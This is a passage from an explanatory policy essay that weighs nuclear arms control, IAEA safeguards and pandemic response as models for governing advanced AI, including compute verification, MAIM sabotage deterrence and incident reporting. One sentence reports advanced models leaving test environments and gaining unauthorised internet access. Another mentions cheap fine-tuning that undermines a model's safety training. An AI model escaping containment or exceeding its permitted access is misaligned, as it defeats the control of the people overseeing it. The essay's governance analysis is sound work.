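Baker is cautiously hopeful about inspections. For each of the main obstacles to an AI treaty, he asks whether some nuclear agreement worked despite a similar or greater difficulty. Governments might have to reveal where their data centres are, for example, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. Companies would worry that inspectors might steal secrets, but nuclear inspectors work with escorts, and the host country can examine their equipment. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost no more than states already accept for inspecting nuclear material.

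He also finds that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher.

Baker's optimism depends on two preparations. Engineers would need secure, affordable ways to check how someone has used a chip without exposing their data. Governments would need to start with a small, incomplete inspection system whose powers they could extend quickly once they had the political will. He warned in 2023 that states would probably accept less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a low priority, though he thought this could change.

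Daley objects that the obstacles make one another worse. Drawing on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare, he argues that the access that reassures one side also exposes the other. Better AI tools for analysing records would catch more cheating, but would also let the inspecting country infer more about the data centre's other work. Restricting what inspectors see would leave some doubt, which domestic opponents of the treaty could use to demand more inspection. Baker's method of comparing one obstacle at a time is poorly suited to finding this problem. Even if he is right that each obstacle is no worse than a nuclear one, together they could still be harder to overcome.

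Detecting a violation does not settle how to respond to it. Baker reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. But when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, Russia denied it, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats more than treaties. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a state that built and controlled superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate its rivals, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. It argues that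 rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished to prevent either outcome, and that a government that expects this will not attempt it. The paper calls this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and argues that the leading AI powers already face it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of escalation that starts with spying on developers and moves to covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks on the buildings, and finally wider hostilities. According to the paper, a government probably could not escape the threat by putting its data centres deep underground. Construction could take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get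 at the site.

Maintaining MAIM would require governments to explain their escalation ladders to one another, build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the ABM Treaty kept both superpowers exposed to attack. They would also have to keep advanced chips away from extremists, who might not respond to threats, and disclose enough for rivals to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services.

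For verification, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies. They criticise a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, and they present MAIM as a way to reach stability without lengthy treaty negotiations. Yet MAIM works best with much of the verification that a treaty would need.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also loose. Mutual assured destruction discouraged states from launching nuclear weapons, and a launch is a sudden event with a clear beginning. MAIM would discourage them from developing a technology, which happens gradually, and the sabotage would come before any attack. A closer precedent, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention, comes from the early 1960s, when the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It held back, and China tested a bomb in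 1964. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Cold War history therefore offers little evidence that great powers would carry out such threats against each other, or that the threats would keep the peace.

Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks on training because training runs are unpredictable, so sabotage could pass for an ordinary fault. But sabotage will not deter a government that mistakes it for a fault, and a government may also mistake a real fault for sabotage and retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper opposing a race to build AI with general human-level abilities, adds that deterrence would be dangerously unstable if AI projects became so resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage that only the threat of missile strikes remained.

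### Would a treaty bind only one side?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject treaties altogether. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They think that counting and capping makes sense for weapons but not for a general-purpose technology. On a single day one model can do legal work, compose fraudulent emails and assist biologists, and an inspector who counted the equipment before and after would notice no difference. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the essay that contains this argument.)

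Their other main argument is that China would cheat. American law would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not have to. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other powers knew about and did not punish, and with the Soviet Union's poor record on nuclear treaties. They add that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain from any rule that slowed everyone else.

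The Soviet Union's record of complying with arms control treaties is mixed. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that the ABM Treaty forbade, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. One could read these cases as an argument for better verification rather than against treaties. But AI resembles biology more than missiles in one important respect, because the same equipment serves both peaceful and forbidden work.

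Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people. They cite estimates that the American lead in these inputs could last five to ten years. Their proposal is hard to reconcile with their claim that computing power cannot be inspected, since enforcing a chip ban requires some idea of where the chips go. They concede that the current controls are being evaded. In February 2025, for instance, Singapore charged three men who had allegedly misrepresented the destination of servers containing restricted chips. Denial has the great advantage of not needing China's consent, but in a crisis it gives China no reason to hold back and does nothing about an accident in an American laboratory.

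### The flattered record and the missing Hiroshima

"The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy", a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval published in Russian, is more sympathetic to international controls but warns that the analogy makes the nuclear record look better than it is. In 1963 Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states could have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine have them today, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their programmes because of the cost, and South Korea and Taiwan because of American pressure, although admirers of arms control credit treaties and inspections. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs anyway.

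Luck helped too. In 1962 American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many nuclear weapons the Soviets had there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters that went to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

These near misses are a good argument for the direct line, which is meant to stop such accidents from leading to war. But they make it hard to know how much the rest of arms control achieved. Eden could claim that Suez had prevented a war because no war followed, and supporters of arms control make an argument with the same weakness when they cite the absence of nuclear war as evidence.

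The essay's other objection is that AI has had no equivalent of 1945 to win public support for controls. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported that advanced models left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the essay, these incidents alarmed Washington but did no large-scale damage and were remote from most people's lives, so they are unlikely to create lasting pressure for oversight.

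The dates suggest that a disaster may be neither sufficient nor necessary for arms control. The Baruch Plan for international control failed soon after Hiroshima, and the superpowers did not sign their first major limit on testing until 1963, 18 years after the bombing. By then they had been through the Cuban missile crisis, in which no nuclear weapon exploded. Baker quotes a retired diplomat who worked on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and called the 1962 crisis "the trigger" for serious negotiations. Kennedy and Khrushchev knew from Hiroshima what a nuclear weapon would do, while today's leaders have seen no comparable event involving AI. Still, a near miss that frightened the leaders themselves might do more for an AI agreement than a disaster that frightened only the public.

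The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) makes the case for acting early. It describes a new initiative to have governments, AI companies and security experts shape the technology together before today's choices limit later ones. The history of multiple-warhead missiles supports this approach. Around 1970 the United States was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile and did not press hard for a ban. Once the Soviet Union caught up, each side faced a threat it would have been better off without, and Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, said he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. One risk of acting early is that negotiators may choose the wrong thing to count.

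Governments can do some of the early work without a foreign partner. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Verification also depends on domestic governance. Under the nuclear treaties, states had to make their own operators track and report what they held before foreign inspectors had any accounts to check.

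## What remedies come with the analogy to the International Atomic Energy Agency?

An "IAEA for AI" is meant for a useful technology that many countries have and a few might secretly turn to dangerous ends, whereas arms control is a bargain between rivals. The remedy is a staff of international inspectors who compare what governments declare with what they find and report discrepancies to other governments. Lawfare notes that this inspection role distinguishes the IAEA from bodies such as the physics laboratory CERN, which mainly do research. *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit* (Kalak, 2026) reports that Altman repeated his call for such an agency at a summit in New Delhi.

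### From the Baruch Plan to surprise discoveries in Iraq

The Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946, would have created an Atomic Development Authority much stronger than the IAEA. The authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities, inspected peaceful research and punished violators. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the plan did not say when the United States would destroy its own bombs, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The Soviet delegation wanted a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons instead. According to the IAEA's *Years in Review*, a United Nations commission held talks for three years without agreement, until the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 effectively ended its work.

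In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, Eisenhower proposed something more modest: an international agency that would help countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, and check that they did not use this help to make weapons. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich thinks he also wanted to make nuclear development look legitimate despite its risks and to draw attention away from the bomb (*Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*). But his plan offered other governments help in return for accepting checks, and it did not require either superpower to give up its weapons. The agency came into existence in July 1957, with both the United States and the Soviet Union on its first board of governors.

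Its inspectors had little to do at first. The early rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, until the board extended them to large reactors in 1963. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, required every member without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all its nuclear material. A committee finished the standard agreement for these checks in 1971, about 14 years after the agency opened.

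Even then, inspectors mostly confirmed what governments had told them. Heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* recounts that Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections but was running secret plants alongside its declared ones. Inspectors found evidence of the secret plants only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the ceasefire terms gave them wide powers. That September, Iraqi officials detained one team for four days before it left with proof of a hidden uranium enrichment programme.

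According to FDD (2021), an American think tank, the agency's board decided that existing agreements already required the agency to establish whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1997 the board also approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to look for undeclared work.

People who want an IAEA for AI usually have in mind the agency as it has been since 1997, half a century after the Baruch Plan. Röhrlich adds that at every stage governments adopted the instruments they were willing to accept, not the most foolproof ones. A leader who proposes the finished institution during a crisis is therefore asking for an agreement that nuclear diplomats never managed to reach quickly.

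### What governments agreed within months of Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and experts in Sweden and Finland were the first outside the Soviet Union to detect the radiation. Governments then moved quickly, according to the chronology in the IAEA's *Decisive Years*. The agency held a conference on the causes of the accident in August, and its members adopted two conventions on 26 September. One commits governments to help each other in a nuclear emergency. The other requires a government to report the time, place and type of any accident that could send harmful radiation into another country. It came into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to it.

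This speed was possible partly because the conventions did not limit anyone's reactors or send inspectors to anyone's territory, and any government could imagine being downwind of the next accident. The agency also already existed, and its experts had written guidelines on emergency planning after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in the United States, so much of the preparation was done before Chernobyl gave governments a reason to sign.

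For a government that has weeks to act, the Chernobyl conventions are a better template than the inspectorate. A convention on AI accidents could oblige governments to report when a system developed on their territory breaks into foreign computers, or when someone steals a dangerous model. It would extend to many countries the arrangement that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. But a government that hides a reactor accident knows that its neighbours' instruments may expose it, as they did in 1986. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI, and a stolen model could circulate for months before anyone noticed. The duty to report would also depend on the same domestic rules for companies as the direct channel between Washington and Beijing does.

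### How safeguards work

The IAEA's safeguards begin with a declaration. A government tells the agency what nuclear material it has, submits the designs of its facilities and gives notice of transfers. Each facility has to list the type, quantity, form and location of its material. This duty is much lighter for the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), which choose the civilian facilities they offer for inspection.

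Inspectors then check the accounts, a process the IAEA compares to auditing a bank. They compare a facility's books with what the government reported and check that the material is there. Opening stock plus deliveries, minus shipments, should equal closing stock. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 900 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If inspectors measure 590 kg, the missing 10 kg is more than the 8 kg that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. But a measuring error of 1 per cent on the 1,000 kg delivered would produce the same gap, so inspectors cannot tell from the accounts alone whether anyone took the material.

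Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras, which help them detect undeclared movements, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container, and a camera records what happens between visits. American Nuclear Society figures from about 2020 list 24,800 seals, 1,563 cameras and 137 remotely monitored facilities.

The agency has more than 275 inspectors, who make over 3,000 field visits a year. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They also wipe surfaces to collect dust, because tiny traces can reveal material that a government never declared. Analysts compare the results with satellite images, trade records and published research, so a government that wants to cheat has to make its false account agree with all of these sources.

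Each year the agency reports its conclusions about every country to its board of governors. If the board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it must report the case to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. A research centre in Vienna counted six such cases (VCDNP, 2022). The agency cannot punish anyone itself. According to Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025), a referral may lead to diplomatic pressure, sanctions or calls for more negotiation.

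### A safeguards system for AI

The fullest plan for copying this system comes from the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, who proposes two linked institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check that countries follow them and, like the IAEA, help countries benefit from the technology. A Secure Chips Agreement would be the counterpart of the NPT. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant.

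The plan starts with national rules. Companies would tell their governments before any training run above a set amount of computation, and might eventually need permission. Belfield puts the threshold at about 10²⁶ operations for now. Chip makers and large buyers would record every transfer of advanced chips, and he thinks a useful registry could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. The international agency would come later, growing out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes.

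| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Proposed counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Governments list nuclear material and facilities | Companies register chips, data centres and large training runs | Nobody has the power to require it worldwide |
| Accounting | Inspectors compare the books with the material | Auditors compare the registry with the chips in the building | Chips sold before the registry began |
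| Seals and cameras | Devices reveal movement between visits | Chips answer coded signals that show where they are or whether they are busy | Makers would have to build in new features |
| Inspection | Inspectors weigh, measure and take samples | Auditors check chips for tampering, and testers look for dangerous skills in models | Trade secrets, and tests that may miss something |
| Consequence | The board reports to the Security Council | Members stop selling new chips | The chip-making countries must stay united |

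Chips are easier to count than plutonium in one respect, because each chip is a single object and a count has no measuring error. But inspectors who find all the plutonium in its sealed container also know that nobody is making a bomb with it, whereas a data centre can have every chip in place and still be carrying out a forbidden training run. AI inspectors would have to learn what the chips were doing. Belfield's partial answer is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with undeclared work, and the auditor learns nothing else about the computation.

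Research on existing inspectorates supports putting these remote checks first. Uppsala University (2026) found that international inspection bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other directly. It recommends continuous monitoring of computing power as the main check on AI, with visits as a backup. This order also meets less political resistance, since companies object most to outsiders entering their buildings.

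Nuclear safeguards have no close counterpart to testing models. A laboratory can measure the physical properties that make uranium dangerous, but a model's skills show up only when someone asks the right questions, so a model that passes every test may still be able to do something that nobody tested for.

Some of the IAEA's methods need no new treaty. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses whether 24 of the agency's tools could work for AI. It rates a public database of news, research papers and company announcements as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA runs such a database and refreshes it twice a day. The paper rates voluntary reports from companies as moderately feasible. A full inventory of a data centre's hardware would be the closest match to the nuclear accounts, the part of safeguards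 that people most want to copy, but the paper rates its feasibility as low because no international body exists that could demand one.

Proposals that borrow the IAEA's name or methods do not always share its purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) draws on the IAEA and the NPT to propose a "Compute Pause Button", with a global chip registry, checks on buyers and hardware designed not to exceed a limit. The proposal aims to stop the largest training runs altogether. The IAEA, by contrast, exists partly to promote nuclear energy, and governments joined it for what they would gain.

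### Uranium, chips and model weights

Whether the remedy fits depends on what the inspectors would count. The two candidates are the chips companies use to train models and the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

| | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors detect them? | Yes, even from traces in dust | Large clusters, yes, by their buildings and power supply; a few chips, hardly | Hardly at all, since they are computer files |
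| Can people copy them? | No, every kilogram needs its own ore and processing | Only with factories that very few companies have | Yes, perfectly, and the owner still has the original |
| Who owns them? | Governments, or operators under close government control | Mostly private companies | Private companies, or anyone who downloads a published model |
| Do they lose their value? | Not for many years | Yes, as faster chips replace them | Only as better models appear |

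In this comparison, chips are a fair substitute for uranium, but model weights are not. Belfield argues that chips are in some ways easier to control. Each nuclear good that suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in countries allied with the United States. Chips also become outdated quickly, so a buyer cannot stay at the frontier for long by stockpiling them. The advanced chips he wants to control are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so nearly all chip trade could continue unchanged.

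The analogy breaks down for model weights. Stolen plutonium shows up as a shortfall in the accounts, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Companies also publish many models on purpose, and people can then change them at almost no cost. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research in which ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough to undermine a commercial model's safety training. An inspector watching large data centres would not see this. Gomes still wants an international body with functions like the IAEA's, working through features built into chips, because he thinks restricting published models would make their users harder to monitor. Those features would help with models that run on new chips, but much less with small models that already run on ordinary computers.

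An AI agency's most important inspections would take place in the United States and China, where the leading companies are. The IAEA offers no precedent for this, because its strictest checks apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers decide for themselves what to show inspectors. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect other countries but leave the United States and China to choose what it could see.

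Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin as a club of American allies without China, because of espionage fears, general hostility and Chinese anger over American chip controls. China could regain access to chips by accepting checks, an option it does not have now. But the IAEA had both superpowers on its board from the start. A club that excludes one of the two leading AI countries cannot reassure its members about that country, which is the reassurance they would want most in a crisis.

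### Three standard objections and the replies

Belfield answers three common criticisms of an IAEA for AI. One is that governments do not agree on the danger of AI, whereas in 1957 they agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis (2023) make this case in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the British research institute Chatham House. They wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. Belfield replies that leading governments already accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that testing new models will supply the missing evidence.

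Nuclear history helps him a little. Röhrlich notes that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the agency's founders as AI does now, and that several of them doubted anyone could stop the bomb from spreading. The incidents of 2026 have also made the strong form of the 2023 position harder to hold. But a government can believe that AI is dangerous and still refuse to let foreigners test its companies' models.

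Afina and Lewis also make the second objection, that AI is software and leaves no physical trace. Belfield accepts this for the finished model but not for its training. By 2030, he writes, the largest training run could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. His answer is convincing for the most advanced models, though he concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if developers found much more efficient methods or learned to spread training over many sites.

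In AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. They see no such input for AI. Smugglers already move restricted chips into China (Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth), and Chinese firms are learning to make their own. Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even an old bomb changes its position in the world. The value of AI, they say, rises gradually with its quality.

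Horowitz and Kahn disagree with Belfield mainly about how long a few firms will dominate chip production. They accept that these firms dominate today but call this temporary, while Belfield expects it to last for the foreseeable future. He accepts that smuggling happens, but thinks there is little of it. Neither side can prove its forecast about Chinese industry. But if Horowitz and Kahn are right, an agency that took as long to build as the IAEA would arrive after the concentration of chip production, its main source of power, had ended.

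The remaining criticism is that the IAEA itself has failed, so there is little to copy. Belfield says most assessments find that it has succeeded. Afina and Lewis, who oppose the analogy, agree with him, calling the agency's inspections extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. FDD is harsher, listing North Korea, Libya and Taiwan as well as Iraq among the countries that worked secretly towards weapons despite safeguards. Whether the agency has failed depends largely on whether one expects inspectors to prevent a weapons programme or to discover it.

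Most critics of the analogy still want an international body, but a different kind. Afina and Lewis suggest a panel of experts like the one that assesses climate science, with national regulators modelled on the American system for approving medicines. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to strengthen existing organisations, such as those that set rules for aviation and telecommunications. These options would be easier to set up, but none of them would detect a secret training run.

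### What inspection could not do in Iran

Iran has tested the last step of safeguards harder than any other country. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed nuclear facilities that the government had not declared. The agency investigated, and its board found Iran in breach in September 2005. The board reported Iran to the Security Council the following February, and the council had passed six resolutions by 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) says that Iran did not comply with most of the resolutions' demands.

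Diplomacy did better for a time. Under an agreement of July 2015, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions, and the inspectors confirmed that it complied. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019 and ended the extra inspections in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month.

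Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* while the strikes were going on. He says such an agency needs access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutral expertise. The IAEA largely had the nuclear equivalents of both, and hardly anyone doubted its main findings on Iran, but "bombs are still falling". Brundage supports an IAEA for AI and thinks chips are easier to track than nuclear material. He concludes that inspectors can establish facts but cannot decide what happens when a government refuses to follow the rules. He also thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 agreement had survived.

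Iran's history supports his argument and also shows the problem from the inspected country's side. Iran lost the benefits it had been promised while inspectors were still reporting that it complied. A government deciding whether to open its data centres to inspectors would want to know what protected it from the same treatment. An AI agency could not rely on the Security Council either, because the United States and China can both veto its resolutions. Belfield's alternative, cutting off the supply of chips, would be a serious threat to a country that imports them but not to the United States, and American export controls already restrict what China can buy.

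The strikes also damaged the inspections. The agency has been unable to check the sites that Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, and it has stopped almost all its work in Iran since they attacked again on 28 February 2026. Seals and cameras are useful because they keep an unbroken record, which Georgia Tech calls "continuity of knowledge". Once that record breaks, returning inspectors cannot just pick up where they stopped. A government that bombed a rival's data centre to stop a dangerous project would probably lose track of the surviving chips and models.

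Brundage also points out that inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched, but could not see whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about that. He expects the same trouble with AI. Inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the thousand largest, and they might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed down research.

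The other difficulty is speed. Negotiators designed the 2015 agreement so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for a weapon if it broke the rules, which left time to respond. Brundage thinks the corresponding interval for AI could be months or hours, and nobody yet knows. The IAEA typically reports on countries such as Iran every three months. If an AI developer could do something irreversible in a week, an agency reporting that often would describe it only after it had happened. Brundage hopes that AI systems could do some of the auditing fast enough to keep up, provided that governments on all sides trusted them.

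## What remedies come with the pandemic analogy?

An inspectorate that reports every three months would be too slow for a harm that can cross the world in days. Public health officials have long dealt with such harms and have institutions meant to work quickly. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors who study pandemics.

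The sentence compares how much attention the three dangers deserve. It doesn't imply that AI would behave like a virus or that governments should respond to it as they would to one. Most of the history in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is nuclear. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, took only one lesson from COVID-19. The public had not been thinking about pandemics beforehand, he argued, so it was not too early to set up institutions for AI.

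*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides the handling of such emergencies into four phases: preventing and preparing for them, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI.

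Someone who treats an AI emergency as an outbreak assumes that the harm spreads by itself, that no enemy directs it, and that the main work begins when somebody detects the first cases. CISAC, which warned against likening AI to a nuclear attack, prefers a comparison with nuclear winter, in which damage passes from one global system to another. Nuclear winter is closer to an epidemic than to a missile attack, but some of CISAC's examples, such as disinformation and polarisation, are already widespread and have no first case to find.

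### How governments respond to an outbreak

SARS, a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. Governments then rewrote the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds more than 190 countries, and the revision took effect in 2007. *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, 2025) describes the new duties to detect, report and respond to such diseases as among the revision's hallmarks.

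The first step is surveillance. Each country must be able to notice unusual illness locally and report it to a national office. The World Health Organization (WHO) also follows press reports and other unofficial sources, and can ask a government to confirm a report. The second step is notification. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event by asking whether it is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, including SARS, it must report even a single case.

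WHO's director-general then decides, after hearing a committee of outside experts, whether to declare an international emergency. The declaration comes with recommendations, which governments may ignore. Governments are also responsible for containment. They isolate the sick, trace and quarantine their contacts, and sometimes close borders. This allows time for countermeasures such as tests, drugs and vaccines.

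Scientists need samples of the pathogen, or at least its genetic sequence, to develop countermeasures. Chinese scientists published the sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and about nine weeks later the first volunteer received an experimental American vaccine. But countries that share samples do not always get the resulting products. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

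Governments amended the International Health Regulations (IHR) in June 2024. The changes took effect in most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* lists a new, higher level of warning, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism to coordinate funding for countries that need to build capacity. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, stresses that WHO gained no new powers.

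WHO's members also adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but no country can sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, governments would quickly hand over samples and sequences and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies made from them. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want to allow anonymous use of the sequences. Developing countries would then have no way to find out who owed them vaccines.

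Negotiators had hoped to present the annex to WHO's annual assembly in May 2026, but they asked for up to another year (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). In September they were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). On 13 November they again promised to finish in time for the assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), more than seven years after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency.

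### What COVID-19 did to the plans

In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan were treating patients with an unexplained pneumonia. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a notice the city's health commission posted online rather than a formal notification. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading from person to person. WHO's expert committee met two days later and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January, but many governments did little for the next month.

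So there were delays at every step, and at the last step governments had been warned but waited. According to ISRM, an institute for risk managers, the core finding of Britain's public inquiry was that a faster and more decisive response could have saved thousands of lives.

Governments also have a reason to report late, because other countries may punish them for reporting. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. Similarly, an AI company that reported an accident before its competitors reported theirs could expect to lose customers.

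Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning to people who expect a crisis to produce cooperation. The official death toll exceeds 7 million, and estimates of the true toll run from 19 to 36 million. Yet WHO had no means of enforcement, and governments competed for vaccines and argued over where the virus came from. Comparing crises, Chatham House concludes that governments cooperate best when the harm falls on all the major powers alike, when everyone can see the cause, and when suitable institutions already exist. The 2008 financial crisis met these conditions better than COVID-19 did. An AI incident could easily resemble COVID-19 on the first two conditions, since a company in one country might have caused it and could dispute the evidence.

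Countries had also planned for different diseases. Planners who think of influenza expect a virus that spreads too fast to stop, so they aim to slow it down, treat the sick and wait for a vaccine. Planners who think of SARS expect to end an outbreak by finding every case, because that worked in 2003. Britain had planned for influenza, and in March 2020 it gave up tracing the contacts of every case. Its inquiry concluded in 2024 that it had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. South Korea, which had fought an outbreak of a related virus in 2015, tested and traced on a large scale.

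Here the source case supplied the remedy, but memory of SARS explains only part of the difference. Canada lost more than 40 people to SARS and still followed a course closer to Europe's than to Taiwan's. China had suffered most from SARS, yet its officials were slow to tell the public about the new virus. New Zealand had hardly any experience of SARS, but in March 2020 it dropped its influenza plan and tried to eliminate the virus, with early success. Elimination was easier for Taiwan and New Zealand because both are islands. The lesson of SARS also became harmful when conditions changed. China kept trying to stop every outbreak until December 2022, although the virus had become far more contagious and vaccines had existed for two years.

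Two officials could therefore agree that an AI incident is like a pandemic and still disagree about what to do. An official thinking of SARS would try to track down every copy of an escaped system, while one thinking of influenza would assume that copies are already everywhere and protect the computers they might attack. The SARS approach makes sense for a system that needs a large data centre to run, and the influenza approach for a small model that thousands of people have downloaded.

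### Reporting, declaring and containing an AI incident

Few proposals for AI emergencies borrow only from public health. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the American government's ability to respond, also draws on counter-terrorism and cybersecurity. But most steps in the health regulations now have a counterpart in some AI law or proposal.

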